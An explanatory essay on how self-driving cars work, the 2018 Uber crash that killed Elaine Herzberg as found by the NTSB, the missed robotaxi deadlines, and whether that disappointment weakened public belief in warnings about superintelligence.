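# Self-driving car disappointment after 2018 and the credibility of superintelligence warnings

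## What was the public told about self-driving cars and superintelligence before 2018?

Researchers had an experimental self-driving car on real roads by the end of the 1980s. Between about 2014 and 2017, carmakers and technology companies told the public that such cars would soon be commonplace. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Over the next few years, the promised robotaxis (taxis with no human on board ready to take over) mostly failed to arrive on time.

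In the years before the crash, a handful of famous scientists and entrepreneurs were also warning that artificial intelligence might one day far exceed human ability and escape human control. One hypothesis is that the trouble with cars lowered people's expectations of AI as a whole, which made these warnings harder to believe. Judging it requires knowing something about how the cars work and what people had heard about both subjects by 2018.

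### How a self-driving car works

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, published a safety report in 2017 called *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*. The report describes four questions that any driver, human or not, has to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do?

Waymo's staff build a detailed three-dimensional map of an area, including its kerbs, lane markings, crossings and traffic lights, before any car drives there. The car finds its position by matching live sensor readings against that map. It detects its surroundings with three main kinds of sensor. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and times their return to measure the distance to whatever they hit. Cameras record colour, which distinguishes a red light from a green one. Radar measures speed and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Software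 then sorts the readings into objects, such as pedestrians, cyclists and lorries, and estimates each one's speed and direction. Engineers call this stage perception.

The software then predicts several paths that each moving object might take. Finally, a planner chooses the car's own path, speed and steering. In Waymo's example, a cyclist is riding in a lane closed by roadworks. The software predicts that the cyclist will move over, and the planner slows the car well in advance to leave room.

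Each stage works from the output of the one before, so a mistake in one stage can cause mistakes in later ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information also gets lost between stages. A typical perception stage passes on a box and a label for each object but drops the surrounding scene, which might have helped the planner.

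Self-driving cars use deep learning mainly for perception. Deep learning is a form of machine learning, which the computer scientist Etzioni (2017) explained to a lay audience with pictures of cats and dogs in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* People choose the categories and label a large number of examples by hand. An algorithm then fits a statistical model to the examples, and the model predicts the labels of new pictures. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which are webs of simple adjustable calculations stacked in many layers. It suits jobs for which nobody can write down good rules, such as recognising a pedestrian from pixels. Grigorescu (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, credited the decade's increasingly rapid progress in self-driving mainly to advances in deep learning and AI.

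It is less clear how much of the car ran on deep learning. Grigorescu describes systems that use it at every stage. But according to the thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the vast majority of companies kept the stages separate, and in that design programmers wrote the planning rules by hand. The thesis argues for a rival design, end-to-end learning, so this contrast suits its case. In end-to-end learning, a single network turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 system in which a small network with one hidden layer of 29 units turned camera and laser images into a steering direction. Modern end-to-end systems often learn by copying human drivers. Their weakness is that no collection of recorded driving contains every situation a car will meet. Situations that a system rarely or never met in training or testing are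 called edge cases.

So the typical self-driving car of 2017 was a hybrid of learned perception and hand-written rules. When one failed, the fault might lie in the deep learning, in the rules, or in the join between them, and a newspaper reader had little chance of telling which. (The mixture has shifted since. Waymo now describes AI at work in mapping, perception, prediction and planning alike.)

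### Levels of automation

"Self-driving" is a vague term, and in 2014 the engineering standards body SAE International tried to replace it with a scale of six levels. The table is based on the summary in SAE's *Automated Driving* and the plainer wording in *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
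| 0 | At most warns or steps in for a moment | All the driving |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed, some of the time | Everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, in some circumstances | Watch the road at all times and do the rest |
| 3 | All the driving, in some circumstances | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving, in some circumstances, even if nobody responds to a request to take over | Nothing, in those circumstances |
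| 5 | All the driving, wherever and whenever a human could drive | Nothing |

SAE International puts the main break between levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over the job of watching the road. For a robotaxi, the step from 3 to 4 matters just as much, because a level 3 car still needs a human ready to take over. A level 4 car is meant to work only within its operating area, which is a set of mapped streets and conditions chosen by its makers. Level 5 has no such limit, and it is probably what most people pictured when they heard that cars would soon drive themselves.

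In 2012 Waymo tested a level 3 system on freeways and found that its drivers trusted the software too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take control when needed. This was part of why it aimed for cars that never hand control back to a driver. Test vehicles have the same problem, though. A car being developed for level 4 usually carries a safety driver, who must watch the road and take over when the software fails, so the car's safety depends partly on human attention until the safety driver is removed.

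The numbering of the automation levels may have misled people too. SAE International stated that the levels imply no particular order of arrival on the market, but NHTSA's late-2018 page told the public that self-driving vehicles would reach American roads "by progressing through six levels". A reader who took the levels as a sequence could think that a car that already steers itself on the motorway was two or three steps from full automation, when it may be nowhere near. NHTSA states today that no vehicle on sale to consumers is self-driving. It avoids the term "self-driving" for the higher levels because people too often wrongly connect it with what drivers have to do in today's cars.

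### Cars that were nearly here

In March 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the electric carmaker Tesla, discussed autonomous driving on stage with Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. According to an edited transcript on Gizmodo, Musk said "I almost view it as a solved problem" and expected to get there "in a few years". But he also said that no existing system could replace a driver, and that the hard part was driving at 10 to 50 miles an hour in built-up areas, with road closures, open manholes, bicycles and children playing. He expected regulators to want another two or three years of proof after the cars were safer than people, and said replacing the world's two billion vehicles would take about twenty years.

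Headlines included less of this. The headline of Berman (2015), *Tesla CEO Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang declare self-driving cars "solved"*, omitted Musk's "almost". Further down, the article mentioned the difficulty of city streets and the size of the world's fleet, along with Huang's announcement that the "big bang of self-driving cars" was about to happen.

Other carmakers made predictions like Musk's. World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) listed Ford, Nissan, Honda, Daimler, Peugeot and Hyundai among the companies that expected to have autonomous vehicles on the road within a few years. It also cited a Business Insider estimate of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. The original estimate seems to have been looser, since The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* reported that it concerned cars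 "with self-driving functionality", which could include a good deal of driver assistance. The Drive responded to the number with a drawn-out expletive, so the public could also find scepticism at the time.

### Machines that might be dangerous

The other story was about AI that did not exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A superintelligence warning here means a public claim that such AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

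The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for concern at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and better-known people soon brought it to a wider audience. In October 2014, Elon Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. Two months later, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

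In May 2014, the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek signed an opinion article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. To show that AI research was moving quickly, the article listed recent landmarks, with self-driving cars first, ahead of a computer's victory in the quiz show Jeopardy! and phone assistants. In October 2016, Hawking again used self-driving cars as an example, calling them and a computer's victory at the board game Go "signs of what is to come", according to the transcript that accompanies the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

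The core of the 2014 argument does not depend on self-driving cars. Its premises are that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. The cars gave readers a reason to feel that the matter was urgent, but even there the four scientists wrote of decades, so a robotaxi that came five years late would not contradict them.

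Musk called autonomous cars "a narrow form of AI" that was no cause for worry, but urged caution about "deep intelligence". The reporter in CBS News' *Elon Musk thinks computers drive better than you do* found it "interesting" that someone who had compared AI to a demon had so much faith in its driving. That reaction suggests that listeners could easily confuse the two kinds of AI.

Claims about self-driving cars and warnings about superintelligence both drew on the impression that deep learning was advancing fast. Etzioni told an audience in 2017 that one simple method lay behind all the recent successes, from speech recognition to cars that stay on the road. But he saw little cause for alarm, because the systems were "savants" that excelled at one task and were useless at the next. A program that could beat the world's best Go players could not cross a street. Anyone who shared this view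 already had a reason to doubt the warnings before self-driving cars disappointed.

### Earlier disappointments

AI had already gone through two "AI winters", periods in which disappointment reduced funding for the field and interest in it. In the 1970s British agencies cut their support after a critical 1973 report by James Lighthill, and the American defence research agency DARPA ended a large programme on speech understanding, according to *AI Winter Sets In*. In the late 1980s the market for the specialised computers then used for AI collapsed, and funding fell again.

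By November 2018, some people thought a third AI winter had already begun, according to TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?*, which cited the "stupid mistakes" of self-driving cars as one sign of deep learning's limits. The earlier winters make it plausible that failure in one area of AI can damage the whole field. But the people who lost patience then were mostly funders and customers, so those winters don't show whether the general public reacts the same way, or whether its doubts extend to warnings as well as promises.

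### The claim in four links

Spelled out, the causal story has four links:

1. The crash and the missed deadlines lowered people's expectations of self-driving cars.
2. The disappointment spread from cars to AI in general.
3. Lower expectations of AI made superintelligence warnings less plausible.
4. Public attention to those warnings fell as a result.

The story depends on all four links holding, and each can fail separately. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four held would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

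The first link could hold without the second if people attributed the problems to something specific to driving, such as traffic or regulators. *AI Winter Sets In* raises the opposite possibility, that the difficulties of autonomous driving might become "indictments of the entire field". Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about what people believe AI in general can do now or will be able to do by a given date, not just evidence about cars.

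The third link contains a psychological question and a logical one, which are easy to confuse. The psychological question is whether people who came to expect less of AI found the warnings less believable. The logical question is whether they should have. Answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second, because an argument can persuade without being sound. People can also think poorly of today's AI and still fear future systems, or fear a machine precisely because it makes stupid mistakes.

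The fourth link is that warnings about superintelligence got less attention after 2018 as a result of the cars' delay. A drop in attention would be consistent with this but would not establish it, because attention to any warning also rises and falls with elections, epidemics, films and the speaker's fame. The link requires that attention would have held up better had the cars arrived on time. If attention did not drop, the link fails even if the other three hold.

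## What happened in the 2018 Uber crash, and what did it show about the technology?

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its investigators had the car's log of what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it.

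### The last six seconds

The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and walking towards the car's lane from well to its left. The table lists the main log entries, where "other" means an object the software could not identify.

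| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
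| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

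The car slowed slightly shortly before the crash, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors detected her in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash, but it predicted her path wrongly. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and a typical goal for objects with that label. A vehicle's goal was usually to continue along its lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. If the new label was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was.

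The software repeatedly changed how it classified Herzberg, and each time it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It therefore tracked her as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or travelling along the next lane, rather than as one person walking steadily across the road.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers had not properly allowed for jaywalkers. Away from a crosswalk, the software did not assign pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road. It could still predict that someone would cross, but only if it tracked them steadily and kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet jaywalkers were not unusual. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training course prepared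 them for it.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), although police tests found that the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road. It could also increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the safety driver could take over. The software did not alert the driver that it was holding back braking.

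When the second was up, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough estimate, which is not the NTSB's, suggests how much this mattered. At 44 mph a car covers 19.7 metres a second, and its stopping distance under constant braking is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 7 m/s² that is 19.7² / (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. The car was only about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, so it could not have stopped in time. But if it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, with roughly a fifth of the energy.

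That figure leaves out the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, which was longer than the time remaining, and the car would still have been going more than 30 mph at impact. Removing the one-second delay would have achieved fairly little unless Uber also let the brakes come on faster. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit fourfold.

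The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brake unit had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

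Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result when it tested a real XC90 on a closed course with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority, so the technical obstacles were solvable.

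### The safety driver

With so much braking disabled or held back, Uber was relying on the safety driver. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

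The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing near the crash site in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. This problem is called automation complacency, and Waymo had seen it in its 2012 tests. Uber's managers made the problem worse in the autumn of 2017, when they cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. They also seldom checked the footage from the driver-facing cameras. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking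 the ban on phones and fired nine of them.

Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes the pressure behind these decisions. Former employees recalled company leaders telling them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber boasted of driving 84,000 autonomous miles a week. Some staff heard that the company had moved to single drivers to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that drivers were poorly trained and cars were often damaged, and urged them to put a second person back in each car.

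### The official findings

In November 2019 the NTSB's three board members voted unanimously that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her. They listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and its lack of measures to keep those drivers from becoming complacent about the automation. They traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

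The board named two other factors. The first was that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Four signs told pedestrians not to cross there, but a decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced it with rocks. The second was Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state did not require companies that kept a person in the car to submit an application or safety plan. Its committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

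The board's formal wording lists the safety driver first, but its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* reported that he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

### Machine learning or management?

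If the crash exposed a limit of machine learning, it was most likely in how the software labelled objects, which is typically a job for deep learning. In more than five seconds, the software never identified Herzberg, a woman with a bicycle, as a pedestrian. But the NTSB mentions machine learning only in passing, and its explanation of the error is not quite consistent. In one passage, the investigators wrote that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, which sounds like the effect of a rule. In their later analysis, they wrote that it could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of jaywalking. Before the final report came out, IEEE Spectrum reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. If so, the labelling error came partly from a decision by Uber's engineers. The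 investigators' later analysis is more compatible with a failure of learned perception.

The wrong labels alone did not make the crash inevitable, because a car can avoid something crossing its path without knowing whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. But Uber had designed the system to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. The system recognized the emergency late, and its design then delayed braking by another second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking and left a single operator in the car with little supervision.

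Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This suggests that Uber could fix this fault within six months. It is weaker evidence that the software had become good at handling surprises, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers already knew what the software had to get right.

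Within days of the crash, Mobileye ran its own software on video of it and said the software recognised Herzberg before the impact, according to The Truth About Cars' *Don’t Expect a Landmark Court Case From the Uber Self-driving Car Death* (2018). Mobileye sells driver-assistance technology, so it had a product to promote, and recognising a pedestrian in one clip is much easier than doing so reliably over millions of miles without false alarms.

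False alarms are also the best reason to think the crash revealed something about the technology as well as about Uber. Uber introduced action suppression because it worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. Reacting to every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind the car, but waiting to be sure means the car will sometimes hit a real person. More reliable perception would reduce both risks, and Uber evidently did not trust its own perception enough to let the car brake at once. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is far easier than driving at 45 mph.

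The crash therefore fits the view that machine perception in 2018 was not yet reliable enough to drive in a city without backup. It is weak evidence that deep learning had reached its limits. Either an attentive driver or the emergency braking that Volvo already sold to the public would probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He also expected it to take a while to get beyond systems that only assist a driver.

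### How the news coverage changed

None of this detail was public in the first days. On 19 March Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault. She said the collision would have been hard for a human or a computer to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway", as Jenkins (2018) reported. The Chronicle reported in its headline that an early probe showed "no fault by Uber", according to the Phoenix New Times. Autoblog (2018) repeated a police account that the car was doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone. The car had in fact approached at about 44 mph, and the limit was 45.

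On 21 March the police released video from the car. Fortune (2018) reported that it showed the car neither swerving nor slowing before it hit Herzberg, and the safety driver looking down. Streetsblog (2018), a site that campaigns for safer streets, argued that the footage disproved an account that had blamed the victim. However, the footage made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video showed.

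CBS News reported that two experts said the car's laser and radar sensors should have detected Herzberg and its computers should have braked. Splinter's *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* criticised a Wall Street Journal headline about the safety driver's criminal record as irrelevant to the crash. By the end of the month, Uber was under scrutiny along with the technology, according to *Scrutiny Turns Toward Uber After First Pedestrian Death by Autonomous Vehicle* (Dawid, 2018).

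The NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 first outlined the technical failure to the public. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) had an accurate headline, but readers could easily conclude from it that the machine was stupid. Much of the explanation was that Uber had stopped it from braking. The full account of the discarded tracking history and the missing safety plan came out only in November 2019, so it was not available to people who answered opinion polls in the spring of 2018 or to commentators who predicted an AI winter later that year.

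### Prosecution, and the end of Uber's programme

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement would keep a civil court from setting a precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to KQED. Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* quotes law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who cautioned that the decision did not exonerate Uber.

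In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported objections from road-safety advocates that the case held only the person in the car accountable. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of the official account, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

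Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later, and in May 2018 the company closed its Arizona operation for good. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car, cameras that chimed when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

The programme lasted two more years. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in the start-up. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

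Uber had reasons besides the crash to give up its self-driving programme. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors had been pressing Uber's chief executive for months to reconsider. Chapman and Hull also cited a damaging lawsuit from Waymo and said companies across the industry had realised that even basic self-driving vehicles would take much more time and money than expected. Aurora chose to start with lorries on long-haul routes, which it considered easier than carrying passengers through cities. By September 2026 Aurora was showing investors a commercial driverless trucking business.

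## Why did the robotaxi deadlines slip?

Uber was one of many companies that hoped to be running robotaxis by about 2020. The table lists the best-known promises and the occasion of each.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, interview with Fortune, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Tesla's cars in about two years | End of 2017 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
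| Mark Fields, head of Ford, company announcement, August 2016 | A level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford postponed the launch to 2022, then gave up |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, online essay, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all the rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota |
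| Elon Musk, call with reporters, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| General Motors (GM), investor presentation, November 2017 | Robotaxis at large scale in big cities, through its subsidiary Cruise | 2019 | Cruise postponed in July 2019 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2022 |
| Waymo, announcement of a deal with Jaguar, March 2018 | A self-driving taxi service for the public | End of 2018 | Waymo opened in December 2018 to a few hundred existing test riders, with safety drivers |
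| Elon Musk, Tesla investor event, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |

Musk's 2019 forecast depended on Tesla sending new software to cars that customers already owned, which the owners would then hire out as taxis. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reports that Musk felt "very confident" of having robotaxis the next year, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them by then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counted these robotaxis at the end of 2020 and found none.

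*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) revisits a wider set of forecasts, a list of 21 industry predictions as it stood in March 2017. By January 2021, twelve of the dates had passed, and none of the predictions had come true. Brooks had doubted the forecasts from the start and clearly enjoyed the result, but the list shows that the missed deadlines went well beyond Tesla.

Some executives admitted the mistake fairly early. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields at Ford, told the Detroit Economic Club that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". He still expected Ford to have a self-driving car in 2021, but said its uses would be narrow because the problem was so complex. Musk made his million-robotaxi forecast less than two weeks later.

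In 2019, Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before he co-founded Aurora, estimated that self-driving cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads as a whole. He expected the first few hundred or few thousand vehicles much sooner, within about five years. That proved roughly right, since Waymo had several hundred driverless cars in service in 2024. It is too early to check the longer estimate.

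### From a good demonstration to a safe service

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described his own misjudgement on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo's predecessor took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public about six years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

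A demonstration covers a few trips, usually with someone ready to take over. A taxi service has to handle whatever happens on every trip in its operating area, including many kinds of rare situation. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, and each arises on average once in a million miles. After a million miles of testing, a fleet will not have encountered about 370 of them, and it will meet a new one about every 2,700 miles. A visitor on a ten-mile demonstration ride would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

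Brooks thought in 2021 that "some pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to delay the industry, even without the very rare situations.

Other road users make testing harder because they react to what the car does. Engineers can record a busy junction and test new software on the recording, but the recorded traffic won't react if the software brakes or swerves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. The company's engineers use simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds to rehearse events such as another car cutting across three lanes of a freeway.

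Driving sometimes also requires understanding what people mean. A police officer directing traffic after a collision may wave a car through a red light, and the software has to recognize that the gesture overrides the signal. Companies had nothing comparable in 2018 to the vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, that Waymo now uses to help with such scenes. The model is too slow to control the car from moment to moment, so faster software does the driving and uses the model's output as guidance.

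Karpathy explained the long delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration may need only one nine. He estimated that Tesla's team got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Karpathy did not say what he was counting. If the unit is a mile driven without killing anyone, human drivers in the United States achieve almost eight nines. At Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years, a team starting from nothing would need between 13 and 20 years to match them. This is only a rough illustration, and Karpathy's rule is an engineer's rule of thumb with no measurements behind it. But the rule explains why outsiders could misread the progress so badly. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every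 hundred attempts, which anyone can notice, while going from 99.99% to 99.999% may take just as much work and removes only nine in every hundred thousand.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also suggested that developers may have spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense that they can now get from general-purpose AI models. If so, a company starting today would need much less time. Karpathy was not sure how much these models provide without further work. A Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, was also doubtful in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), pointing out that even the best models still make things up and that a car cannot just try again after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because newer competitors are betting that these models will save them time.

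### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Even a company whose cars were ready would have had trouble knowing it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet is exactly that dangerous. Its chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, and its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no more dangerous than this, its developers need a run of death-free miles so long that a fleet at the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

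n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years. Google's whole fleet drove 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode between 2009 and 2015, about half of one per cent of the distance the test requires.

This is the best case, with no deaths. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out stricter tests and repeated the calculations for injuries, which are far more common than deaths and therefore quicker to measure. The years in the table are for the same 100 cars.

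| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Using deaths | Using reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, given a perfect record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this if it is true) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

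Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them, and would need other methods such as simulation. They also assumed that the cars would not change during testing. Engineers keep changing the software, however, and it is debatable how far miles driven by an old version count as evidence that a new one is safe.

The calculation means that a manager in 2018 could not have known from test miles alone whether it was safe to remove the safety driver, though it does not directly explain any missed deadline, because no American regulator required 275 million death-free miles before a launch. Miles with a safety driver are also weaker evidence than they look. Waymo's engineers say a human on board can smooth over awkward situations without anyone realising the software would have struggled.

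### Money, regulation and marketing

Robotaxi deadlines slipped partly because the work went slowly, mostly due to technical difficulty. The dates were also unrealistic, and marketing had a good deal of influence on them.

Tesla's 2019 event is the clearest case. Reisinger (2019) wrote in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* that questions were growing about whether the company could meet its production goals and stop losing money. At the event, Tesla estimated that a robotaxi could earn a gross profit of $30,000 a year. Asked about the figures, Musk replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there". Brooks believed that such predictions pushed up Tesla's share price. GM also announced its 2019 target to investors. Carmakers had to convince shareholders that technology companies would not leave them behind, so being the only firm with a distant date was a disadvantage.

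Regulation mattered less than the companies sometimes suggested. Arizona allowed cars with nobody on board from March 2018, yet Waymo launched there that December with safety drivers in the front seats, which the law did not require. Rules did delay some designs. American safety standards were written for cars with steering wheels and pedals, and in 2024 GM cited regulatory uncertainty when it shelved the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi that had neither. But ordinary cars with added sensors did not face that obstacle, and they were also late.

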